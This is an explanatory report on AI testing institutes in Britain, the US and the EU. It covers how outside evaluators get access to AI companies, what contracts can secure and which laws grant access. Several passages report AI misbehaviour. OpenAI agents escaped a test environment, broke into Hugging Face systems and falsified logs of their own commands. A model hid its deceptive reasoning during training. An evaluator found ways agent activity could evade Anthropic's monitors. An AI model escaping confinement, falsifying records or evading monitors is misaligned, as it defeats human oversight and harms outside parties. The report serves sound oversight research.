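The American institute also began without a statute. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI led to the US AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department placed inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), its agency for measurement and technical standards. In August 2024 the institute signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. The memoranda promised it access to major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*.

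President Trump revoked Biden's order in his first week back in office. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*, Lutnick complained that others had used national security as a pretext for "censorship and regulations". The centre would now help companies develop voluntary standards, test for national security risks and look for hidden weaknesses in foreign models. It kept many of the institute's functions.

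Interference became more open in 2026. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes three episodes. In April the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, after four days, which Transformer attributes partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic, his former employer. In May the Commerce Department deleted, without explanation, a section of its website about testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models. Burns's successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since also served as acting director, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*.

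By autumn the centre had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). A September order had directed departments to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" (TechRadar, *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*). According to a report relayed in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and answer to the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had asked staff to report informally to a White House office.

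These accounts rely on anonymous sources, but they agree with each other, and one source was a White House official who defended the move and blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Others told the Associated Press that closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The National Academies' advice on statistical agencies also favours closeness to the top, but through a formal reporting line. An informal line leaves no record of what the White House asked for.

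#### Its part in vetting models

So far the centre has had little influence on the decisions its tests should inform. According to Transformer, it played only a minor part when the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and when the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The centre apparently tested one of the Anthropic models days before the model went offline, but the outcome depended on a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

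An executive order of June 2026 then gave the main role in cybersecurity testing to security agencies instead of the testing institute. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), these agencies develop a secret test of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency both sets the threshold and decides which models cross it. The government then asks the developers of those models for up to 30 days' access before they release them to selected partners. Because one official does both jobs, no one outside can catch a mistake. There are good reasons to keep a test secret if it could teach attackers something, but they don't apply to the rules of the procedure. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the administration finished its voluntary testing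 framework in August and had not published it.

#### Money and bills

The centre receives $10 million a year from Congress. The British institute's £66 million is about $88 million, nearly nine times as much. Transformer puts the gap at almost six times because it adds half of a $10 million loan that the centre can spend over two years, but a loan is a poor basis for hiring permanent staff. By either estimate, the United States is home to most of the leading companies but spends far less than Britain on testing their models.

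Several bills would write the centre into law:

- **The Future of AI Innovation Act**, which four senators from both parties introduced in February 2026, would make the centre permanent and have it work on voluntary standards and tests, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*.
- **The Great American AI Act**, a House draft from June, would authorise $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. It would also override some state AI laws, which cost it the support of most Democrats.
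- **The AI Security and Innovation Act**, a narrower House bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte, would raise funding to $20 million and order a study on moving the centre out of NIST. The House science committee advanced it in late June, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported.

An authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would still decide each year how much money to provide. The mandate's wording matters as much as the funding. Kratsios supports a statute, but he told Congress that the centre should concentrate on standards, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. A law with that emphasis could make the centre permanent but reduce its testing work. It would also leave the director as exposed to removal as Burns was, unless Congress added legal protection.

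### The EU AI Office

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission, the EU's executive, powers over AI companies that the British and American institutes lack. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, test general-purpose models and fine their developers. The EU's AI Office is part of the Commission's department for digital policy and does not hold these powers itself, so its staff need the Commission's authority to act if they find a model dangerous. The Commission also promotes European AI companies and negotiates trade with the United States, so it may have reasons to delay that are unrelated to the test results.

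The AI Act requires national authorities to use their powers independently and impartially, but it does not similarly separate the AI Office from the Commission. The office's position resembles that of the data protection authority in *Commission v Austria*, but the office is not covered by the "complete independence" rule that decided that case.

The EU's AI Office has some protection from national governments, because the EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from them. The AI Act also provides for a panel of independent scientists who can alert the office to a dangerous model. But these safeguards do little when the Commission prefers not to act. A company can challenge a fine in court, but an outsider would find it much harder to challenge a decision not to act against a company.

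### The American choice between powers and protection

US lawmakers who want stronger testing face a problem that their British and European counterparts do not. Under the Supreme Court's ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can dismiss at will the heads of agencies that exercise executive power. Congress could strengthen the testing centre in four steps, and each step would weaken its director's claim to removal protection:

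1. The centre tests models that companies volunteer, and publishes the results.
2. It can compel companies to hand over models and logs, the records of what an AI system was asked, what it answered and what it did.
3. It licenses the private organisations that audit models.
4. It can block a model's release.

The first step is mostly study and reporting, where the ruling leaves the most room to protect the director from dismissal. At the second, the centre would carry out a mandate against private companies, and at the third and fourth its work would resemble that of the Federal Trade Commission. The draft Great American AI Act would take the centre to the third step. A director with the power to stop a dangerous release would therefore be the easiest to dismiss, and could be dismissed as soon as they used that power.

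Even the first step does not guarantee protection from political control while the centre is part of the Commerce Department. A purely advisory centre would need to move out of the executive branch to be reasonably safe.

Congress could instead divide the work between the commerce secretary, whom the president can dismiss anyway, and a testing body under Congress, like the Congressional Budget Office. The secretary would have the power to demand models, and the testing body would run the tests and publish the results. The statute could require the secretary to pass on each model within, say, ten working days. If the secretary held one back, the testers could at least report that it was missing. But a secretary who never demanded a model would have nothing to pass on, so the statute would also have to define which models companies must submit.

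The Federation of American Scientists proposes another way to divide the work for the secret cybersecurity tests. Research centres that work for the government under long-term contracts, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, would assess the standards, and security agencies would keep the final decision. The centres' contracts restrict outside work, which keeps them financially independent of AI developers, but they still depend on the Department of Defense. The proposal therefore protects the tests from companies better than from the government.

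Outside the United States, lawmakers can give a body both powers and protection from political control, as the EU has done for data protection authorities. Parliament could do the same for a British testing body.

### Who designs a test and who runs it

An institute with a statute and a good budget may still depend on others to carry out its tests. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) describes this dependence with a framework called PAAI, which stands for power, access, adequacy and independence. Power consists of design authority and infrastructure authority. Design authority is control over what testers examine, which tasks they use and how they score the answers. Infrastructure authority is control over the computers, data, money and model access that a test needs. Access covers the terms on which others provide those resources, such as time limits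 and rules on publication. Adequacy means the test is rigorous and suits the setting where people will use the AI system. Independence is the evaluator's ability to choose, run, publish and repeat tests without anyone else's approval.

Whoever holds the two kinds of authority determines what sort of arrangement results:

| | Controls the infrastructure | Does not control the infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
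| **Controls the design** | Constrained independence: the evaluator can do its own work, within its budget | Dependent innovation: it designs tests that it cannot run or sustain alone |
| **Does not control the design** | Execution without design: it runs tests that others wrote | Extractive collaboration: it supplies data, tasks or labour for others' tests |

Adan and colleagues applied the framework to 12 African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025. The only two that reached high independence controlled both design and infrastructure. One of them, at the Ugandan organisation Sunbird AI, studied speech recognition using computing time bought with a foundation grant. Control over design alone never produced more than partial independence. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that this is partly true by definition, because the ability to run and repeat a test counts towards independence. They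 also treat a charitable grant as the evaluator's own resource while it lasts, which is generous by the standards for secure funding, since a foundation can decline to renew a grant after an unwelcome report.

#### Three joint tests

To check whether scarcity might explain the African results, Adan and colleagues examined three joint tests by an international network of ten government institutes, most of them in rich countries. They recorded what each institute did in each test, which gave 29 records.

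In November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes led a pilot test of one of Meta's Llama models. In February 2025 Singapore led a test of two models in ten languages, using more than 6,000 translated prompts, and Britain led a part on cybersecurity. In July 2025 the same two countries led tests of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with software tools. In all three exercises, the leading institutes ran the main tests and built the tools for analysing them.

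Kenya, the network's only African member, had a growing role in the exercises but did not control them. In the language test, its staff labelled and analysed the answers in Kiswahili. For the agent test, they wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, which added risks from their own region to the evaluation. But the leading institute ran those tasks on its own platform and supplied the scoring rules. Four non-leading institutes contributed substantially to the design of that test, and Kenya's was the only one of them with no record of running models. The AI Office, by contrast, ran cybersecurity tests but has no recorded part in designing any of the three exercises.

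The arrangement may have made the testing less accurate. In the agent test, automated scorers disagreed with human reviewers in 15 to 41 per cent of cases, depending on the scoring model. Disagreement was usually most frequent in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenyan staff could check the Kiswahili answers, but other institutes controlled the scoring tools. The data are not enough to show that this division caused the errors, because automated scorers often do worse in languages with little training data.

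Money does not fully explain who ran the models, since Canada has no recorded model runs either. Some institutes may have preferred to specialise. Adan and colleagues worked from published reports, which may describe the leaders' work in more detail than other participants' work. They plan interviews to find out how the institutes agreed on their roles. For now, they recommend that each participant lead at least one part of a joint test, receive models and computing power directly, and keep the right to publish separately and reuse the tools.

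The British institute helped to lead all three exercises and ran models in each, so it looks independent. But the pilot and the language test used models whose files anyone can download, so no developer could withdraw them. With a closed model such as GPT-6 Astra, the developer controls access. Under the framework's definitions, even the best-funded institute then moves towards dependent innovation, because it designs tests that it can run only while the company allows it.

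### The four protections at three institutes

The table rates each body's legal protections on the invented institute's scale, from 0 for no rule to 3 for a statute that an outside body can enforce. It counts only rules specific to that body. It describes practice in words because the institutes are too new for a fair score.

| Protection | UK AI Security Institute | US centre (CAISI, now CAISSI) | EU AI Office |
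|---|---|---|---|
| Removal protection | 0. Ministers can replace the director, and moved the whole institute in July 2026 | 0. The White House removed a director after four days, and the post had no permanent holder in November 2026 | 0. The Commission can move the head to another post |
| Secure funding | 1. £66 million a year under government commitments, with another £120 million promised | 0. $10 million a year, which Congress decides annually, plus a loan | 0. The Commission decides how much of its own budget the office receives |
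| Right of access | 0. Companies volunteer their models, and Anthropic reportedly withheld one in 2026 | 0. Companies volunteer their models under agreements | 3. The Commission can demand information, test models and impose fines, but only since August 2026 |
| Scientific autonomy | 0. The institute publishes research, but no law stops ministers from holding a report back | 0. The administration stopped publication of model assessments in June 2026 | 0. The Commission controls what the office publishes, though independent scientists can raise alerts |

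## What outside AI testers need to see and what companies allow

The British and American institutes can test an unreleased model only if its developer agrees. Outside testers, meaning people or organisations that are neither the developer nor part of the state, need the same consent and lack government backing. How much they can find out depends on what the company lets them see.

### Seven kinds of access

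Anyone with an account can question a released model, but its answers can be ambiguous. If a model refuses to plan a cyberattack, it may be unable to plan one, or its safeguards may have stopped it. To find out which, a tester needs a version without the safeguards. The table pairs each kind of access with a question that would be hard to answer without it.

| Access | Question | Who can usually grant it |
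|---|---|---|
| Queries to the released model | Can an ordinary user talk the product into helping with a cyberattack? | Anyone can buy it, but the developer can close the account |
| A version without safeguards | How much would the model help an attacker who had got past the safeguards? | Developer |
| The model's internal workings, including copies saved during training | Did the model show signs of deceiving its trainers and later stop showing them? | Developer |
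| Logs | What did the AI agents do, step by step, during an incident? | Whoever ran the system |
| Deployment data | How often do staff overrule the system, and who complains about it? | Organisation that uses the system |
| Internal documents | What did managers know about a weakness when they approved the release? | Developer |
| Staff interviews | Which safety checks do engineers skip or distrust without ever having written it down? | Developer |

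Testers need access to a model's internal workings, the numbers it computes between a question and its answer. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) explains why they also need copies of the model from earlier stages of training. Signs of deception can become more common during training and then disappear from view because the model has learned to describe its reasoning in innocent terms. While OpenAI was training o3, the share of cases in which the model said it suspected it was being tested rose from 2 per cent to over 20 per cent. A tester who saw only the finished model would have missed this rise.

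Logs are essential after an incident, but they can be incomplete or falsified. In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped from a sealed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two nonprofit testing organisations, METR and Redwood Research, studied the logs and estimated that about 10 per cent of the agents' activity was missing. The agents had also learned to falsify the record of their own commands, and this affected about 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators reviewed.

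No number of test questions can replace deployment data, the information on how people use a system after its release. If a tester sends 1,000 typical requests and gets no harmful answers, the true rate of harmful answers could still be as high as 0.3 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. For a system that handles 10 million requests a day, that could mean up to 30,000 harmful answers daily. Real users also behave in ways that testers do not foresee. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says it is very hard to make sure that results apply much beyond the settings tested.

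### What the developer holds and what the user organisation holds

The information outside testers need may be spread across several organisations. Kalkar and colleagues distinguish between what developers know and what the organisations deploying their systems know. Developers have the training data, test results, version records and details of the safeguards. A hospital or bank that deploys the system has records of its daily operation, complaints and cases in which staff overruled it. Often nobody collects this deployment information, even when a developer runs its own product.

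Suppose the ministry that funds the invented institute buys an AI system to recommend training courses to jobseekers. In March 2028 the share of women to whom it recommends technical courses falls from 30 to 22 per cent. The ministry's records show the fall and how often its staff corrected the system, but only the developer knows whether the model was replaced that month. The institute would need the ministry's data to measure the effect on jobseekers and the developer's data to check whether a new model could explain it.

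An audit office's right to question an agency is of limited use if the agency depends on a supplier for the answers. Michigan's unemployment insurance agency, for example, relied on an outside company for data from its automated system. Kalkar and colleagues cite research showing that the agency failed to give the state's Auditor General credible, complete and timely data, which hampered later audits.

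Kalkar and colleagues would let testers report "insufficient evidence" as a valid finding. Without that option, a company might do better by withholding a damaging file than by handing it over.

### AEF-1 and the four assurance levels

Two proposals help readers judge whether a tester saw enough. Stosz and colleagues wrote the first, AEF-1, for the AI Evaluator Forum in 2025. It sets minimum conditions for a credible independent test. As Adan and colleagues summarise them, testers need:

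1. technical access, which means at least the freedom to send any query and ideally a view of the model's internal workings;
2. enough computing power to repeat tests and explore unexpected results;
3. enough time for a thorough assessment;
4. control over the scope, the methods and the presentation of results;
5. openness about the methods.

AEF-1 covers one test at a time, so a company could meet every condition and still not invite the same tester again. Adan and colleagues address this problem in their own framework by looking at who controls the resources.

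The second proposal, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), defines four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, which grade how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At higher levels, they take less on trust and examine the whole organisation, including how it makes decisions about safety. Only an AAL-4 audit can rule out that the company has deceived the auditors about something important.

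Brundage and colleagues regard AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and recommend it as a baseline for all developers of the most capable models. They want the leading companies to reach AAL-2 soon, with more access to non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements. They consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible. Several of the 48 authors work for organisations that carry out such assessments and would gain from more demand for them. But saying that the top levels are not yet feasible goes against that interest, because it implies that no outside tester can yet promise to detect a determined deception.

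### Access by invitation

Most outside testing has been done through a remote connection to a model shortly before its release, and the companies decide whether it happens. Anthropic's safety policy provides for outside evaluations "as appropriate", and OpenAI's provides for them when they are "available and feasible". The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' industry body, also recommends outside assessments where appropriate. This discretion lets a company invite testers when it expects good results.

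Companies often place limits on the outside testers they invite. Kalkar and colleagues report that developers have restricted details about their models and set extremely short deadlines. They also cite an average of about two months between a leading company's releases. A three-week test would take about a third of that time, and its findings may not apply to the next version. Brundage and colleagues write that companies negotiate each contract separately and the public rarely sees the terms.

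Even so, invited testers can publish criticism. In February 2026 Anthropic argued in a risk report that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low, and it gave METR non-public material for a review. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR (2026) also published both its original review and the version it updated after Anthropic's response, and explained the differences.

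### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an outside tester who works inside an AI company with access similar to an employee's. METR did the first such assessment in March 2026. One METR staff member spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat the systems that monitor the company's own AI agents. The tester found that changing one setting could make an agent's activity look like traffic that the monitors did not cover. METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Because of another bug, the monitors missed agents that worked for other agents. Anthropic fixed that bug within 24 hours of hearing about it.

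The investigation at OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident was harder. METR and Redwood Research had planned two days on site but needed six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. They could not send queries to the model involved, so the investigation did not meet the first AEF-1 condition. Using AI to analyse about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries cost roughly $400,000 in computing credits.

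In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to host an outside team permanently, with desks, company laptops and permissions similar to those of the company's own risk assessors. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised employee-like access too. Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, but the two companies had not yet agreed on what Faculty could see and how it would report.

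Later that month President Trump and leading AI executives signed a one-page accord that included independent evaluation. Trump called it "morally binding", but it does not specify how the reviews should work. More than 200 researchers signed an open letter listing minimum conditions, including broad access, independent control of findings and protection from retaliation.

### Who decides what testers publish

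Amodei had said that embedded evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publications. By 8 October Anthropic had apparently softened its position towards some evaluators.

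Anthropic told Reuters that testers it had worked with before decide their own methods, conclusions and publications. With new firms, it reserves the right to comment on reports and approve them. If Faculty, the first evaluator that Anthropic embeds, counts as a new firm, this right would apply to it. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. Reuters also saw an existing contract that can bar testers from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. A company that decides what is confidential can remove much of a report without rejecting it, so these terms differ less than they seem to.

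Pressure can also reach the employees whom testers want to interview. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this and said it was completing contracts with outside assessors. One of the two said former colleagues were afraid to speak, which would make them poor sources for testers.

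### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In its next, much deeper assessment, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The company gave METR staff data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and let them interview employees. On 5 November METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the speedup to AI.

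The published report left out most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR's summary, which uncutnews' *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints in German, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions on risk and say whether they depended on redacted material. METR included a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss, and acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal.

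Anthropic's reason for keeping the data confidential was that it could speed up other AI developers, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that revealing what drives the acceleration would be commercially damaging and "risks handing out a road map for others to go faster", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

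That reason is plausible, because faster progress elsewhere would increase the risks METR was studying. But Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, and readers cannot tell whether a given redaction served safety or the company. For example, METR found, with little confidence, no major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months. The blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible obstacles, so outsiders cannot test the forecast.

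Despite the redactions, METR published its criticism that Anthropic's public risk report of August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". The redactions disadvantaged readers who do not already trust METR, and a second qualified reader would help them. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving full reports to company boards and in some cases to regulators. A government testing institute could read the unredacted version and state publicly whether the evidence supports the conclusions.

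### The companies' case on security and trade secrets

An embedded evaluator may overhear conversations and see how engineers solve problems, which redaction can't prevent, and may later join a competitor. Details of how a company confines its AI agents could help attackers. Courts can also order companies to hand over documents, as a federal court did with a security consultant's report after a data breach at the bank Capital One. As long as hosting evaluators is voluntary, a company that hosts them takes risks that a more secretive rival avoids.

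Charnock and colleagues reply that working on site can be safer than working remotely, because thieves can steal remote testers' passwords. Companies can give testers company laptops, record what they open and check material before it leaves the building. Patent lawyers already inspect rivals' source code on secured computers under similar rules. Some senior US bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. An evaluator under such a rule may pose less risk than an employee who can move straight to a competitor.

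Some safeguards against leaks would weaken the assessment. According to Reuters, the companies have discussed having employees watch evaluators at work and barring an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. An employee is unlikely to admit to skipping a safety check while a colleague from management listens. Few people are qualified to do this work, so the ban would also leave fewer testers who can compare companies. A waiting period after the assignment addresses much of the worry about leaks without putting an observer in every interview.

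The replies are strongest on theft but weaker on publication, because the same fact can be both a trade secret and the best evidence of danger. The cause of the acceleration at Anthropic is one such fact. A rule that lets a company redact trade secrets but not unfavourable findings doesn't settle these cases, so someone other than the company has to weigh secrecy against disclosing the danger.

### Terms for a contract

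Charnock and colleagues recommend settling the terms before an assessment starts, while the company does not yet know what the testers will find.

They want evaluators to see what the company's own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers (who study whether models follow human intentions) can see. The contract would cover access to systems, documents and staff, and set out how evaluators can ask for more. The company would have to grant further requests unless it had a specific reason to refuse, which it would share with the evaluator. Kalkar and colleagues add an arbitrator who can choose between the original request and a safe alternative.

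The security terms would include company laptops, vetting, activity records and rules on storing and deleting notes. These terms need limits too, because a company that controls all the evaluators' notes can see which weakness they are pursuing, much as a ministry can when it hosts the secure room for its own evaluation. A contract could let only a separate security team read the activity records, and only to investigate suspected misuse.

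Evaluators would protect their independence by keeping control of the text of their reports, disclosing conflicts of interest and accepting no payment that depends on the result. They could also rotate between assignments, as resident inspectors at nuclear plants do, to avoid growing too close to the staff. But each new evaluator must then learn the company's systems. Where there are too few evaluators to rotate, colleagues from outside the company can review the findings instead.

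The legal terms would include a safe harbour, which is a promise not to sue testers or close their accounts for good-faith work within the agreed scope. The contract should also preserve testers' right to report wrongdoing to the authorities and specify what happens if a court demands their records.

Evaluators would publish detailed reports at least every three months. The company could redact only narrowly defined kinds of sensitive information, and the evaluators would say whether the redactions affected their conclusions. Serious problems would go first to a named senior employee and then to the board. Charnock and colleagues favour a route to a government body for the most serious unresolved cases, but expect that to be hard to agree on while participation is voluntary.

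They also discuss an exit clause, which would let a company block publication of the findings as long as the public learned that the assessment had taken place. The clause might persuade nervous companies to take part, but it would keep the most important reports from being published. They ultimately recommend that companies should not be able to block findings.

These proposals borrow heavily from banking, nuclear power and food inspection. The security routines should transfer well, but inspectors in those industries have legal authority, and a plant cannot end the relationship because it dislikes a report. The evidence from inside AI companies comes from temporary assessments, which lasted three weeks, six days and about 11 weeks. None of them tested what happens when a permanent team publishes damaging findings.

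### What a contract can copy from a statute

A ministry can threaten an institute's budget and its director's job. AI companies may have no such hold over a tester, but they control access to the models being tested. METR, for instance, is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though companies give it access and computing credits. If the ministry cuts the invented institute's budget, the institute can drop other projects and finish its report on job training, or survey the trainees itself. A tester who loses access to an unreleased model has no substitute. A budget cut also appears in public accounts, whereas nobody outside may notice that a company has stopped inviting a critic.

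METR and Redwood Research edited the structure, emphasis and tone of their Hugging Face report after comments from OpenAI, and said that they removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They also said that the risk of deterring companies from inviting outside evaluators after serious incidents influenced how they drafted and redacted the report. Concern about future access therefore put pressure on them, in addition to any demand by OpenAI.

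| Protection | What a contract can copy | What it cannot copy |
|---|---|---|
| Removal protection | A fixed term that the company can end early only for stated causes, such as a security breach | A duty to invite the tester back |
| Secure funding | Computing power, and any fees, for the whole term | Income that does not depend on the next contract |
| Right of access | A list of systems, records and staff, with deadlines, written reasons for refusals and an arbitrator | Access to companies that refuse to sign, or to the records of organisations that deploy the system |
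| Scientific autonomy | The tester's control of methods and text, a short list of permitted redactions and fixed release dates | The public's ability to check evidence that stays secret |

Better contract drafting can narrow the gaps in the first two rows. If a company signs a tester for two years and must decide on renewal after the first, reports from the second year cannot affect that decision, although they could affect the next one. The contract could also require the company to announce and explain any early termination, so that it could not quietly drop a critic. Testers who work with several companies depend less on any one of them, which is another reason to oppose a ban on simultaneous assignments.

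Records held by organizations that use a model are harder for testers to get. A developer cannot grant access to the complaint records of a hospital that uses its model, so the tester needs a separate agreement with the hospital. Companies with problems to hide also have less reason than others to sign any access agreement.

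## Whether the law gives outside AI testers a right of access

An access contract binds only the company that signs it, so testers need a law to get evidence from an unwilling company. How much a law helps them depends on who counts as a tester, what a tester may demand, who rules on a refusal, and how the tester is protected from the company and the state. By December 2026, neither the EU nor California, New York, Illinois or Connecticut had given outsiders a general right to an AI company's logs. EU researchers have such a right against large online platforms, but it covers few AI systems. EU officials have such a right against AI developers, but outsiders cannot use it. Illinois will give such a right to auditors whom the companies choose.

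### Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act regulates online platforms and search engines. Its strictest duties apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, such as TikTok and Google Search, once the European Commission has formally designated them. Article 40 lets researchers obtain unpublished data from the companies that run these designated services. Researchers apply to the digital services coordinator, a national regulator, in the country where the company has its EU base, which for most large American platforms is Ireland.

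To become "vetted researchers", applicants must show that they:

- belong to a research organisation, such as a university;
- are independent of commercial interests and disclose who funds the work;
- can keep the data secure and confidential;
- need the data, and the time they ask for, in proportion to their purpose;
- will study a systemic risk in the EU, such as harm to elections or public health, or a company's measures against one;
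- will publish their results free of charge.

The last condition helps researchers, because a company cannot easily demand silence in return for data that the regulator released on condition of publication.

A request then goes through four steps:

1. The coordinator checks the application. The Commission's detailed rules, in force since October 2025, allow 80 working days for this.
2. If the coordinator approves, it sends the company a reasoned request with a deadline, so the researchers do not have to negotiate for access themselves.
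3. The company has 15 days to ask for changes, on two grounds only. It can argue that it does not have the data, or that access would seriously endanger its security or confidential information such as trade secrets. It must also propose another way to meet the request.
4. The coordinator decides within 15 days and can amend the request.

Kalkar and colleagues cite the third step as a precedent for their proposals on licensed verifiers. Under that step, a company that refuses must offer an alternative, as it must under the model access clause for the invented institute.

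Companies that break the act risk fines of up to 6 per cent of their worldwide turnover. The Commission has used this power to protect researchers' right to claim access, without vetting, to data that anyone can already see on a platform. In December 2025 it fined X 120 million euros for three breaches, including obstructing researchers' access to public data. The fine came almost two years after the Commission opened the case, which is too slow for a researcher with a three-year grant.

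Article 40 protects researchers fairly well from the state. The law requires coordinators to act with "complete independence", a phrase the EU's Court of Justice relied on when it ruled against Hungary over its data protection commissioner. A coordinator can withdraw a researcher's status only if the researcher no longer meets the conditions, and must hear the researcher first. But the article does not stop companies from suing researchers or closing their accounts.

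Some AI systems already come under the act because they are part of a designated service. Google shows AI-written summaries in its search results, and in January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation under the act into how X uses the chatbot Grok. A separate chatbot needs its own designation. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users for ChatGPT's search function in the six months to September 2025, well above the threshold, but user numbers alone do not trigger the duties. Even designation would not give testers everything they need, because Article 40 covers data about a public service. It would not give them access to an unreleased model or to the logs of agents that a company uses only internally. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face, for example, were in an internal test at the time.

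### Articles 91 and 92 of the EU AI Act

Under the AI Act, the right to unreleased information belongs to the Commission. Article 91 lets it demand the technical documentation that developers of general-purpose models must keep, and any further information it needs to check compliance. Logs should qualify if they bear on a duty in the act. If the information is insufficient, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets its AI Office evaluate the model. The Commission can then demand access through a remote connection or other technical means, and can ask for the source code.

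Outside testers have only a small role. The Commission may appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, including members of the act's panel of independent scientists. The panel can also ask the Commission to demand information that the panel needs for its work. In both cases the Commission decides whether to act. A university team that is not on the panel has no right to make a request and can only pass on its concerns.

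When a developer refuses, the Commission itself judges the refusal and can impose a fine, which the developer can challenge in the EU's Court of Justice. This gives the Commission more power than any tester has under a contract, but the Commission also chooses the target, appoints the experts and decides what to publish. The act forbids members of the scientific panel to take instructions in their work, which protects their judgement but does not ensure that the Commission calls on them. These powers have applied only since August 2026, so the courts have not had time to settle how much information counts as necessary.

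The act also requires developers to give technical information to companies that build products on their models. Kalkar and colleagues want developers to have a similar duty to verifiers who assess a system in use. A tester hired to examine a hospital's AI system could then get the model's version records from its developer.

Developers can sign a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code adds a requirement, quoted by Charnock and colleagues, that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" evaluate signatories' models. The company still selects the evaluators, so a critic has no right to be chosen.

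### Illinois: access for an auditor the company hires

Illinois has gone furthest among the American states. Its governor signed SB 315 in July 2026, and from January 2028 the law requires yearly outside audits of large AI developers. It applies to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models with more than 10^26 calculations. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026) reports that only a handful of models now exceed the computing threshold, though analysts expect about 30 by 2027.

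The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to be competent and to have experience working with experts on the safety of advanced models. The auditor and the company may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor gets "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including complete versions of documents that the company published with redactions, but the company can require the auditor to work on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying.

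The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the section of the act that requires it to write, publish and follow a safety framework. But the company writes the framework itself. An auditor can report that a company skipped a test it had promised, but has much less to report if the company promised little. The act does require the framework to cover certain subjects, including how the company uses outside testers and how it manages the risks of its own internal use of AI, so logs of internal agents could be "reasonably necessary" in some audits. The framework concerns only catastrophic risks, which the act defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident, so it doesn't cover everyday harms such as biased hiring advice.

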